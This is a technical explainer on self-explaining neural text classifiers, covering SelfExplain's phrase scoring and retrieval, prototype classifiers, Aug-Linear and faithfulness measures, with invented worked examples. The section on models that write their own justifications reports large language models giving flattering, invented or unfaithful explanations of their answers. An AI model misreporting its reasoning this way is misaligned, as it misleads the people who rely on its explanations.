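# Self-explaining neural text classifiers with phrase-level and prototype-based explanations

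## What a self-explaining text classifier is

A text classifier is a program that assigns text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, "positive" or "negative" for a review, or one of fifty types for a question. Most text classifiers are now neural networks, and an ordinary one returns a label and a probability without an explanation. A self-explaining text classifier is a neural classifier with added components that produce an explanation together with each label. The explanation may be a list of phrases from the text with a score for each, or a few training texts that lie close to the new one in the network's internal representation.

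Large language models can also classify text, but small dedicated classifiers are still used, mainly because they are faster and cheaper. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a self-published guide for practitioners, puts the typical delay at 0.5 to 5 seconds for a large model and 10 to 70 milliseconds for a specialized one. The large model can also cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision. These ranges depend on hardware and text length, but even the low end matters to anyone who sorts millions of messages a day.

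### How an ordinary classifier works

A text classifier might have to label the restaurant review "the soup was good but the service was slow" as positive or negative. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The nine words here are common enough to be one token each, while a rare word would be split into several. The classifier also puts a special classification token, called CLS, before the first word.

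Each token then becomes a vector, and the vectors pass through the encoder, a pretrained transformer. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each token's vector with information from all the other tokens, both before and after it. The encoder outputs one vector per token, which represents the token in its context. The two occurrences of "the" in the review therefore start from the same vocabulary entry but end up with different vectors. BERT, the model that made this design standard, has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers, a limit of 512 tokens and about 100 million parameters, according to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026).

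To label the whole text, the classifier needs a single vector, the text embedding. It usually takes the encoder's output at the CLS token. Averaging or summing the token vectors works about as well, as Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues found in *SELFEXPLAIN* (2021), which introduced a classifier that scores phrases. The last layer, the head, turns the text embedding $v$ into one score per label, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

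$$z = Wv + b, \qquad p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Suppose the logits for the soup review are 1.2 for negative and 0.4 for positive (all numbers in this example are invented). The exponentials are 3.32 and 1.49, so the probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31, and the classifier returns "negative".

The parameters come from two rounds of training. Pretraining picks 15 percent of the tokens in ordinary text, hides most of them, and trains the encoder to predict the originals. In fine-tuning, the builder adds a head and trains on labeled texts to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. For the soup review, the loss is 0.37 if the correct label is negative. *BERT* (2018) updates all the pretrained parameters during fine-tuning, so the encoder also adapts to the task.

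Nothing in this procedure makes each of the 768 numbers in the text embedding interpretable. Each number may already depend on every word in the review when the head multiplies it.

### Explaining afterwards or from within

One response is to leave the classifier unchanged and apply a separate, post-hoc explanation method after training. For text, these methods usually produce attributions, which estimate how much each word contributed to the prediction. Some attribution methods delete or mask words and record how the output changes, while others use derivatives of the output with respect to the input. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor et al., 2025) presents a software library for transformers that includes ten of these methods. One explanation typically takes 10 to 100 extra passes through the model, or 5 to 20 gradient computations. Post-hoc methods work on existing models and are often the only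 option for them. However, they only approximate how the classifier works, so their explanations can be wrong.

A self-explaining text classifier produces its explanation in the same pass as the label, and the parts that produce the explanation are trained along with the rest of the network. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts such networks into five families by the form of the explanation: attribution scores, transparent functions, human-readable concepts, prototypes and logical rules. A prototype here is a learned vector that represents a group of similar training examples. "Self-interpretable", "inherently interpretable", "ante-hoc" and "explainable by design" are names for the same broad idea.

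Explanations also differ in what they refer to. A local explanation points to parts of the text being classified, such as "the service was slow". A global explanation refers to the training data or to patterns that hold across texts. It might show a training review that complains about a forty-minute wait, or state that complaints about waiting generally make a negative label more likely. Either kind can be post-hoc or built in.

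### What counts as a good explanation

Suppose the classifier has learned to label every review containing "but" as negative. An explanation that highlights "slow" in the soup review will satisfy most readers, but it will be wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led to the model's prediction, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to people. Highlighting "slow" is plausible but unfaithful, and a faithful explanation would highlight "but". The paper gives the example of a judge who relies on a model's forecast of reoffending and assumes that its explanation gives the real reason for the forecast. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

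People cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because they would have to understand the model already, and then they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to yes-or-no verdicts, because an explanation loses information by simplifying, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. Built-in explanations need the same evaluation. Researchers once treated attention weights as inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

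Since nobody has a reference copy of the model's true reasons, tests of faithfulness use stand-ins. Two common ones come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that give snippets of the input as their reasons. Write $p(x)$ for the probability of the predicted label given the full text $x$, and $r$ for the snippet:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

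Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction weakens when the snippet is removed, so a high score means the snippet mattered. If deleting "the service was slow" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.69 to 0.25, the score is 0.44. Sufficiency measures whether the snippet alone is enough to recover the prediction, and lower scores are better. If the phrase alone gives a probability of 0.87, the score is −0.18, because the classifier gives "negative" a higher probability without the praise for the soup. Both measures are flawed in practice because deletion leaves fragments like "the soup was good but", which resemble little in the training data, and some of the change in the output may come from that unfamiliarity.

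Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) defines a model as simulatable when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs. In forward simulation, the person predicts the model's output for a given text. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees a text, its label and the explanation, and predicts the label of an edited version. For example, if the explanation shows that "slow" counted heavily against the soup review, the person should expect a positive label when "slow" is changed to "quick".

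Human tests are expensive, so some researchers train a second model to make the predictions instead, as in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that a language model used this way can predict without using the explanation. When that happens, its success is weak evidence of the explanation's value.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the answers and do better at their task, even though the highlights would not describe how the system computed them.

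### The self-explaining neural network

The architectural meaning of "self-explaining" owes most to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They start from linear regression, which people can read for three reasons: the inputs mean something, each coefficient gives the size and direction of one input's effect, and the effects simply add up. Their network keeps the sum but lets the coefficients vary from one input to the next:

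$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

The $h_i(x)$ are a few interpretable features, each measuring how strongly something is present in the input. The $\theta_i(x)$ are weights that a neural network computes separately for each input. The explanation is the list of features with their weights.

The soup review can be described by two features, praise for the food and a complaint about the service, both present with value 1. If their weights towards "positive" are 1.1 and −1.9, the total is −0.8, which gives "positive" a probability of 0.31. This is the same probability as before because the earlier logits also differ by −0.8. English speakers tend to put their verdict after "but", so if the review instead reads "the service was slow but the soup was good", the network can assign weights of, say, 1.8 and −1.2. The total is then 0.6 and the label is positive. A linear model with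 fixed coefficients on these two features would give both reviews the same score.

This freedom creates a problem. A sufficiently powerful weight network could do all the classification itself and then hand out arbitrary weights that happen to sum to the right total. Weights of 5.0 and −5.8 also give −0.8. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that without further constraints their model is no more interpretable than any other deep network. Their remedy is a penalty during training:

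$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \left\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^{\top} J^h_x(x) \right\rVert$$

The first term is how the output actually responds to small changes in the input. The second is how it would respond if the weights stayed fixed and only the features changed, where $J^h_x$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features. Training reduces the difference between the two terms, so that around each input the network behaves like a linear model with the weights given in its explanation. A factor $\lambda$ sets how much this penalty counts relative to the classification loss.

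They want explanations to have explicitness, faithfulness and stability. Explicitness means that people can understand the explanation immediately, so the features must be few and readable. Faithfulness means that features with large weights really matter to the prediction. The additive form makes this easy to check, because setting a weight to zero removes only that feature. In the soup example, removing the complaint lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.69 to 0.25. Stability means that similar inputs get similar explanations, so replacing "slow" with "sluggish" should leave the weights nearly unchanged.

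On handwritten digits, the strongest penalty tested lowered accuracy only slightly, from 99.11 percent with no penalty to 98.7 percent. The self-explaining networks also gave much more stable explanations than the post-hoc methods tested. But the experiments used images and tables, and the paper named language as a next step. Text is harder for this approach because words are discrete, so a word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel can be made slightly darker.

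The equation shows how weighted features produce the output, but not why the features have those weights, which come from a network as opaque as any other. Ji and colleagues warn that a separate structure for contributions does not by itself make them meaningful, because without explicit constraints the intermediate values may encode spurious correlations.

### Models that write their own justifications

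Recent papers often use "self-explanation" in a different sense, to mean a paragraph that a large language model writes to explain an answer it has just given. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call such text highly plausible but "questionably faithful", for three reasons. First, the model has no access to the internal process that produced its answer, and it generates the explanation the same way it generated the answer. Second, asking for an explanation may itself change the decision. Third, models are prone to flattery, invention and bias, any of which can produce a coherent but misleading explanation. The weights reported by the additive network above are terms in the sum that gives the label, but a written explanation has no such link to the computation behind the answer.

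Written justifications can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar questions. A second model tried to predict each answer to the altered question, and it made 11 to 37 percent fewer errors when it had access to the explanation. Explanations from other models helped less, which suggests some self-knowledge. Yet 5 to 15 percent of the explanations led every model used as a predictor to the wrong answer. In one case GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

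Other tests find cruder failures. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose between short profiles and state what a rejected profile lacked. In about 32 percent of the specific complaints, the profile contained the fact the model said was missing. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) reports that in 4 of 20 tasks, a model's predictions largely fitted the data but its stated rule implied a different boundary between the classes. Training may help. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, improved measured faithfulness on three classification tasks by training models on one-word explanations derived from an attribution method. This training does not guarantee a faithful explanation for each individual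 label.

### On the decision path or beside it

Even among classifiers with explanation components in their architecture, the link between explanation and label varies. The first thing a builder has to settle is whether the label passes through the explanation component, or whether the network computes the component beside it. The decision path is the chain of computation that ends in the label. With the component on that path, the layout is:

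text → encoder → text embedding → explanation component → head → label

Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) built a classifier of this kind in *PROTOTEX*. Its explanation component measures the distance from the text embedding to each of 20 prototypes, and the head receives only those distances. They set the head's bias term to zero so that the logits would depend only on the distances.

With the component beside the path, the text embedding feeds two branches:

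text → encoder → text embedding → head → label

text → encoder → token vectors and text embedding → explanation component → explanation

SelfExplain has this second layout. Its head computes the label from the text embedding alone, while other layers score phrases of the input and retrieve phrases from the training data. Those layers have their own terms in the training loss, so they help train the encoder. After training, however, an engineer could delete them without changing any label. Das and colleagues criticize the retrieved training examples for this reason, saying they are "not directly integrated in the decision itself".

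A good quick test for any design is whether the trained classifier can still produce its labels after the explanation component is deleted. If it can, the labels don't depend on the component, and only experiments can show whether its explanations are faithful. Otherwise, the explanation at least reports quantities that the classification head used, although the encoder that produced the text embedding is as opaque as before. Such a design also limits the head to the information that the component passes on, which in the prototype case is 20 distances instead of a full text embedding.

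Some designs give the classification head both the explanation component's output and the text embedding. Deleting the component would then change some labels, but the head may have learned to rely mostly on the embedding. A builder using this design has to measure how much of each logit comes through the component before presenting the component's output as the reason for a label.

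## Scoring the phrases of the input

A classifier that explains its labels with phrases needs a rule for which phrases to consider and a way to calculate a phrase score for each. The phrase score measures how much the phrase counts towards the predicted label.

### Choosing the phrases

Single words are the simplest units, but their scores can be hard to read. Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, argue that existing methods tend either to pick out words scattered across the text or to give many words low scores. Their method favors continuous stretches, although they tested it on genetic sequences rather than ordinary text. Phrases can also capture meaning that comes from combining words, such as the praise in "not bad", which neither word suggests on its own.

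SelfExplain takes its phrases from a constituency parse, a tree that groups the words of a sentence into nested grammatical units. The review from the previous section, "the soup was good but the service was slow", splits into two clauses joined by "but". Splitting each clause further gives eight phrases besides the whole text: "the soup was good", "the soup", "was good", "good", and the corresponding four for the service. The main argument for parsing is that people can understand these phrases out of context. However, "but" is not on the list, because a conjunction normally gets a part-of-speech tag and no phrase of its own. If the classifier had learned to label every review containing "but" as negative, the explanation could not include the real reason.

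Parsing also adds a second trained model, which makes its own errors. The parser from Stanford University's NLP group uses a different model for each language, and each model's phrase types depend on its treebank, the collection of parsed sentences used to train it. Scoring every phrase takes a lot of computation on long documents. *Unsupervised Keyphrase Extraction via Interpretable Neural Networks* (Joshi, Balachandran and colleagues, 2022) adapts SelfExplain to scientific papers and news articles, and keeps only the noun phrases to reduce this computation. This works better for topics than for opinions, because it leaves out phrases such as "was slow".

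A builder can avoid the parser by considering every span, or unbroken run of words. A text of $n$ words has $n(n+1)/2$ spans, so the soup review has 45, including "but". This leaves out no candidate, but the number of spans grows quickly, reaching 131,328 for a text of 512 tokens. Many spans are also awkward to read. *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (2023), which presents a method for finding related spans automatically, lists as a limitation that a span may start or end in the middle of a phrase and make little sense.

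The other parser-free option is n-grams, which are runs of a fixed number of words. The soup review has nine single words, eight pairs and seven triples. Some of these also cut across phrases ("was good but"), and they miss any pattern longer than the chosen length. But short n-grams recur across texts, so a builder can list them for the whole training set and check how the classifier scores each one.

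### How SelfExplain scores a phrase

SelfExplain represents phrase $j$ by the average of its token vectors, $u_j$, and the whole text by the text embedding, $u_S$. The head is the usual one, except that it first applies a function $g$ to the text embedding:

$$l_Y = \text{softmax}(W_y\, g(u_S) + b_y)$$

Here $g$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Beside this path, the local layer makes three calculations for each phrase:

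$$t_j = g(u_j) - g(u_S), \qquad s_j = \text{softmax}(W_v\, t_j + b_v), \qquad r_j = l_Y[c] - s_j[c]$$

Here $c$ is the label that the head predicted, and $W_v$ and $b_v$ are parameters of the local layer. Rajagopal and colleagues describe $s_j$ as the label distribution without the contribution of phrase $j$. On that reading, a low $s_j[c]$ means that the prediction weakens without the phrase, so the phrase gets a high score $r_j$.

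In this invented example, every vector has two entries, the first for praise and the second for complaint. The text embedding of the soup review is (0.4, 1.2), and the head uses these numbers directly as the logits for "positive" and "negative". The probability of "negative" is then 0.69, as before. The four token vectors of "the service was slow" are (0.1, 0.9), (0.2, 1.4), (0.1, 1.5) and (0.0, 2.2), which average to (0.1, 1.5). Those of "the soup was good" are (0.7, 0.5), (1.1, 0.4), (1.2, 0.5) and (1.8, 0.2), which average to (1.2, 0.4). No entry is below zero, so $g$ changes nothing.

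The scores now depend on the local layer's weights. The table gives the results for two settings, both without a bias term. In the first, the local layer has the same weights as the head. In the second, it has the same weights with their signs reversed.

| Phrase | $t_j$ | $s_j$ for "negative", same weights | Score | $s_j$ for "negative", reversed weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the service was slow | (−0.3, 0.3) | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
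| slow | (−0.4, 1.0) | 0.80 | −0.11 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| the soup was good | (0.8, −0.8) | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.83 | −0.14 |
| good | (1.4, −1.0) | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.92 | −0.23 |

Scoring phrases with the head's own weights ranks "good" as the top reason for a negative label. Reversing the weights reverses the ranking and gives a sensible result, with "slow" as the main reason.

### What the score measures

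The order of the subtraction causes this. A vector for the text without the phrase should be the whole minus the part, $g(u_S) - g(u_j)$, but the published formula subtracts the whole from the part. The local layer can compensate by learning weights with the opposite signs to the head's, but nothing in the design ties the two sets of weights together, so whether it does depends on training.

The training loss has a term for the local layer that is lower when a weighted sum of all the $s_j$ gives the correct label a higher probability. If the correct label is "negative" and the four phrases in the table count equally, their average is 0.42 with the head's weights and 0.58 with reversed weights, so this review would push the local layer towards the sensible ranking. This happens only because the phrase vectors lean towards "negative" less strongly, on average, than the text embedding does.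 If they leaned more strongly, the same loss would favor the head's weights, and the phrases that best support the label would get the lowest scores.

The loss also conflicts with the score. Training rewards a high probability for the correct label in $s_j$, whichever phrase is supposed to be missing, but a low probability gives the phrase a higher relevance score. When the head is right, the highest-scoring phrases are therefore the ones on which the local layer does worst at its own training task. Rajagopal and colleagues compared the labels from the local layer with those from the head on SST-2, a set of sentences from movie reviews, and found an agreement of 96.6 percent by F1 score. This confirms that the local layer learned to predict labels, but not that the phrase scores have the right sign, because the layer could reach the same agreement with either kind of weights.

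Even with the right signs, $s_j$ is not what the classifier would predict for the text without the phrase. SelfExplain never deletes the phrase from the encoder's input, and it computes $s_j$ with different weights than the probability $s_j$ is subtracted from. The comprehensiveness measure described earlier does rerun the classifier without the phrase, so its value can differ widely from SelfExplain's score for the phrase.

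These conclusions come from reading the formulas, and the released code may implement the layer differently. A misprint in the formulas is unlikely, because Joshi and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with SelfExplain, use the same subtraction and also describe the result as the input without the phrase. Their results give some indirect support to the scores. They took every noun phrase with a positive score as a keyphrase, and these matched human-marked keyphrases better than six other methods on three of four datasets, which would be less likely if the scores were inverted. But the margins were only 0.5 to 2.2 points of F1, and they did not compare against noun phrases picked at random.

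A separate problem is that phrase vectors contain information from outside the phrase, because they are averages of contextual token vectors. The vector for "slow" may reflect the "but" earlier in the sentence, so a high score for "slow" might not mean the word itself was responsible. In the extreme case, an encoder could copy the sentiment of the whole text into every token vector, and all phrases would get nearly the same score.

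### What the published examples look like

Some of SelfExplain's published explanations are convincing. For the sentence "too slow, too long and too little happens", the top phrases include "too long" and "too little happens". For "nervous breakdowns are not entertaining", they include "are not entertaining", which keeps the negation that a word-level explanation could lose. One negative review jokes that the Iditarod, a long sled-dog race, lasts for days and that the film only felt as if it did. The top phrase, "for days", is a reasonable choice, although a reader needs the rest of the sentence to see why.

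Other examples are odd. One review calls a film corny, schmaltzy and predictable but still rather heartwarming, and SelfExplain labels it positive. The top phrases include "corny" and "schmaltzy", which count against that label. Another review complains about the lack of a comprehensible narrative, and a top phrase for the negative label is "comprehensible". An inverted score would produce results like these, but contextual vectors might too, since the vector for "comprehensible" can include the effect of "lack". A handful of examples isn't enough to tell the two causes apart.

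At least some of the published examples don't match the method's own definition of a phrase. A sarcastic review about Matt Damon and Ben Affleck gets a positive label, with "the structure of the film" as the explanation. That phrase expresses no opinion and doesn't appear in the printed review, which has "the structure the film takes". Another published phrase, "the lack of", is not a complete unit in a standard parse.

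The explanation can also be unstable, changing after small edits to the input. For "it's a very charming and often affecting journey", the top phrases are "often affecting" and "very charming". When Rajagopal and colleagues removed "very" and added "of people" at the end, "of people" moved to the top of the list.

### Weighting every span

The phrase scores can instead be part of the decision path. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review of explanation methods, describes a design that builds a vector $h_{ij}$ for every span from the vectors of its first and last tokens. The classifier gives each span a weight and averages the span vectors with these weights, and the head computes the label from the average. With a learned vector $q$ for scoring the spans, a simple version is:

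$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le l} \exp(q \cdot h_{kl})}, \qquad v = \sum_{i \le j} \alpha_{ij}\, h_{ij}, \qquad z = Wv + b$$

Deleting the weights would leave the head without an input, so this design passes the deletion test from the previous section. Because the head is linear, each logit also splits exactly into one share per span:

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_{i \le j} \alpha_{ij}\,(w_c \cdot h_{ij})$$

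where $w_c$ is the row of $W$ for label $c$.

A span's share is its weight multiplied by how strongly its vector favors a label, so the weights alone can be a misleading explanation. Suppose "the service was slow" has a weight of 0.6 and its vector favors "negative" over "positive" by 1 logit, while "the soup was good" has a weight of 0.4 and its vector favors "positive" by 2. The shares are 0.6 towards "negative" and 0.8 towards "positive", so with no bias and no other spans, the classifier returns "positive". If the explanation showed only the weights, the complaint about the service would appear to be the main reason for the positive label. A builder who uses this design should display the full shares, which take very little extra computation.

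Overlapping phrases are harder to deal with. "Slow", "was slow" and "the service was slow" are all candidates, and the classifier can spread its weight among them or put it all on the longest. *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (2022) presents a related classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another by making a decision for each span. Without training on human explanations, it tended to rely on long spans made up of shorter ones. Hiding all the long spans in 10 percent of training cases raised accuracy on individual spans from 84.75 to 87.91 percent. This made the explanations more precise, but accuracy on whole sentences did not improve in the same way. Another option is to add a term to the loss that rewards a high sum of squared weights, which favors a few large weights over many small ones.

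The span vectors still come from contextual token vectors, so a span's weight may reflect words outside it. A stricter approach is to select words instead of weighting them. In the extractive rationale model of Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), one network selects part of the text, and a second network predicts the label from that part alone. The omitted words could still affect the prediction indirectly, because the first network processes the whole text and could in effect predict the label itself, then select words that signal it.

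### Adding up n-grams

The way to keep outside information out of a phrase's score is to encode the phrase by itself. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training*, do this in a model called Aug-Linear. They split each text into n-grams and pass every n-gram through a language model separately, with no surrounding text. In their main experiments the language model is a BERT encoder that they first fine-tuned on the task. They then add up the resulting vectors and fit a linear classifier on the sum. For two labels, the logit is:

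$$z = \beta + w^{\top} \sum_i \phi(x_i) = \beta + \sum_i w^{\top}\phi(x_i)$$

The vector $\phi(x_i)$ represents n-gram $x_i$, and $w$ is a single vector of learned weights. The second form of the equation shows that the explanation is exact because each n-gram contributes one number, $w^{\top}\phi(x_i)$, which is the same in every text. After training, one can calculate these numbers once, store them in a dictionary and discard the encoder. Classifying a text then only requires looking up its n-grams and adding their values.

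An ordinary linear classifier on n-grams is just as transparent, but it has to learn a separate coefficient for each n-gram. That works badly for longer n-grams because most of them are rare. The 2,313 training sentences in a dataset of financial news contain 39,597 different three-word sequences, and 91 percent of these appear only once. Aug-Linear learns one weight for each entry in the encoder's vectors, however many n-grams there are. It can also score n-grams that were not in its training data. Singh and colleagues trained a model on single words and pairs, had it score three-word phrases, and compared the scores with human ratings of how positive the phrases were. The rank correlation was 0.71, against 0.49 for an ordinary linear model trained directly on three-word phrases. This supports the plausibility of the scores, whose faithfulness follows from the equation.

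Exact contributions still need careful reading when n-grams overlap. In one fitted model, "not bad" has a positive coefficient, although "not" and "bad" each have a negative one. A model that uses both single words and pairs adds all three. With invented coefficients of −0.5 for "not", −1.4 for "bad" and 2.5 for "not bad", the phrase would contribute 0.6. A display that shows only the largest coefficient would overstate this contribution by a factor of about four.

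The additive form also limits what the classifier can learn. Like the linear model with fixed coefficients in the previous section, a model that uses only single words gives the soup review the same score when its two halves swap places. With pairs, the only difference is that "good but" becomes "slow but", so the model can express the change of emphasis only through those two coefficients. It cannot represent interactions between words that are far apart. Singh and colleagues ran into this limit when they used the method to predict brain activity in a person listening to stories. Two of the brain locations they examined seemed to respond to "me" or "you" combined with "says", and these words may be far apart in a sentence. A decision tree predicted activity at both locations better than the additive model did.

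This restriction lowers accuracy. A fine-tuned BERT classifier scored 4 to 6 percentage points higher on the four text classification datasets. Singh and colleagues narrowed the gap by letting Aug-Linear label the texts on which it was most confident and passing the rest to BERT. When each model handled half of the texts, average accuracy was about half a percentage point lower than with BERT alone. However, the texts passed to BERT are the difficult ones, and they get no exact explanation.

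## Retrieving phrases from the training data

Phrase scores cover only the text being classified. SelfExplain also has a global layer, which retrieves phrases from the training data that lie close to that text. Rajagopal and colleagues illustrate it with a review that praises a soup, for which the layer retrieves "great food" and "excellent taste". They prefer phrases to whole training texts because phrases are more specific. With a whole text, the reader has to guess which part matters.

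### Building and searching the phrase store

The builder first parses every training text and collects all the phrases in the parse trees. This collection is the phrase store. Each stored phrase $k$ gets a vector $q_k$, the average of its words' vectors $e(w)$ from the encoder's embedding layer:

$$q_k = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{w \in k} e(w)$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of words in the phrase. The embedding layer is the lookup table at the bottom of the encoder, so $e(w)$ represents a word before attention adds context. The local layer instead averages vectors from the encoder's final layer.

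Training changes the embedding layer, so the stored vectors go out of date. SelfExplain therefore recalculates them all at a fixed interval of training steps. This takes only lookups and averages because the vectors come from the embedding layer. If they came from the final layer, the encoder would have to process the whole training set each time.

However, the stored vectors carry less information. An average of word vectors ignores word order, so "slow but not bad" and "bad but not slow" get the same vector. A phrase also has the same vector wherever it occurs, so "good" in "the soup was good" is indistinguishable from "good" in "nothing was good". The retrieval formula doesn't use the label of the text that a phrase came from, so a phrase from a negative review can appear as the explanation of a positive label.

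To search the store, the global layer compares each stored vector with the text embedding $u_S$ by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

$$d(u_S, q_k) = \frac{u_S \cdot q_k}{\lVert u_S \rVert \, \lVert q_k \rVert}$$

It returns the $K$ phrases with the highest similarity. Rajagopal and colleagues tried 5 and 10 in their main experiments.

Suppose the store has three phrases, and the vectors again have one entry for praise and one for complaint. The text embedding of the soup review is still (0.4, 1.2). All the numbers are invented.

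| Stored phrase | Vector | Inner product with the review | Cosine similarity | Softmax of the similarities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a forty-minute wait | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.12 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| friendly but slow | (0.9, 1.2) | 1.80 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| great food | (1.5, 0.2) | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

With $K = 2$, the layer returns "a forty-minute wait" and "friendly but slow". The plain inner product would put "friendly but slow" first because its vector is longer. Fast search libraries often rank by inner product, so a builder who uses one has to scale all stored vectors to length 1 first.

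The example assumes that the review and the stored phrases use the same two axes, which may not be true in a real encoder. The query comes from the encoder's final layer, while the stored vectors come from its input layer. Their cosine can be calculated because they have the same number of entries, but training has to align the two spaces for a high value to reliably indicate that the phrase and the text are similar in meaning.

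### Training the global layer

During training, the global layer has to predict the correct label from the retrieved phrases alone. It adds up their vectors with weights $w_k$ and passes the sum through a small classifier of its own, where $g$ is again the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$l_G = \text{softmax}\Big(W_u\, g\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k q_k\Big) + b_u\Big)$$

If both retrieved phrases in the example have a weight of 0.5, the sum is (0.5, 1.05). Using these two numbers directly as logits gives "negative" a probability of 0.63. If "negative" is the correct label, the global layer's cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}_G$ is 0.46.

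Whether this loss can align the two spaces depends on how the weights $w_k$ are obtained. Selecting the top $K$ phrases gives the encoder no gradient, because a tiny change in the text embedding usually leaves the selection unchanged. If the $w_k$ are free parameters, $\mathcal{L}_G$ trains the word vectors and the layer's own classifier but not the text embedding. It trains the text embedding only if the weights depend on the similarities. Rajagopal and colleagues describe the retrieval as learned end to end, which suggests similarity-based weights, and they define a softmax over the similarities that could supply them. However, in their formula for $l_G$, they specify only that each $w_k$ is a real number.

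That softmax is also very flat, because cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so no phrase can get more than $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the share of another. "Great food" gets 0.23 in the table even though it suggests the opposite of the label. In a store of several hundred thousand phrases, every share would be close to zero, too small for any phrase to be worth showing to a reader. The usual remedy is to divide the similarities by a small constant, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. A temperature of 0.1 would change the three shares to 0.57, 0.43 and less than 0.01.

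The full training loss combines the global layer, the local layer and the ordinary head:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \mathcal{L}_G + \beta \mathcal{L}_L + \mathcal{L}_Y$$

Each term is a cross-entropy loss on the correct label. Rajagopal and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 for $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and used 0.1 for both in their main accuracy results. For the soup review, the head's loss is 0.37 and the local layer's is about 0.55 with the reversed weights from the previous section. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at 0.1, the total loss is 0.47, and the two explanation layers contribute about a fifth of it. With both at 1.0, the total would be 1.38, and the two layers would contribute almost three quarters.

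The explanation layers add little training time or memory use. On SST-2 with XLNet, a pretrained transformer comparable to BERT, the ordinary classifier completed 2.74 training steps per second. With both explanation layers and $K = 5$, the classifier completed 2.50 steps per second and used 1.03 times as much memory as the original. With $K = 1000$, it completed 2.20 steps per second and used 1.07 times as much memory as the original.

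A larger training set could require more memory, because the store grows with it. SST-2 has 68,222 training texts. If each contributed ten phrases, the store would hold about 680,000 vectors, which take 2.1 gigabytes at 768 numbers per vector and four bytes per number. Repeated phrases have identical vectors, so merging them saves space without losing information. Once the store exists, the global layer needs only the text embedding, so it can explain a new text without parsing it.

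### Why the label does not depend on the retrieved phrases

SelfExplain's classification head computes $l_Y$ without using the explanation layers or any stored vector $q_k$. After training, replacing all the stored phrases with unrelated ones would therefore change every retrieved explanation without changing any predicted label.

Under the published equations, Das and colleagues are therefore right to object that the retrieved examples are not part of the decision. The phrases may still be informative, since they depend on the same text embedding as the label. But the head and the global layer can use different aspects of that embedding, in which case the phrases would reflect something largely unrelated to the label.

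An implementation could also add the explanation layers' outputs to the head's logits, so anyone who reuses the released code should check how it computes the label. Even if the code adds these outputs, they might have little effect on the label. In the soup example, the head favors "negative" by 0.8 logits and the global layer favors it by 0.55. If the global layer's logits were multiplied by 0.1 and added to the head's, the total margin would be 0.855, and about 6 percent of it would come from the retrieved phrases.

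A nearest-neighbor classifier chooses a label entirely by retrieval. It finds the training texts closest to the new one and returns their most common label. Das and colleagues tested one that used the BART-large encoder to detect propaganda in news sentences. It reached an F1 score of 0.67, averaged over the two labels, while the same encoder with an ordinary classification head reached 0.75. Their prototype classifier, described in the next section, was meant to keep the link to training examples without lowering the F1 score.

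### What SelfExplain retrieves

Some of the retrieved phrases fit well. For a review that complains about the lack of a compelling narrative, the global layer returned "empty theatres" and "tumble weed". For "too much of the humor falls flat", it returned "infuriating".

Many other retrieved phrases contradict the text. The model retrieved "held my interest" and "intriguing, observant" for the review "very bad", and "mesmerizing portrait" for "nervous breakdowns are not entertaining". It retrieved "all surface psychodramatics" for a review that calls a French comedy "utterly charming". In about six of the 13 examples in the appendix to the SelfExplain paper, the retrieved phrases have the opposite sentiment to the text.

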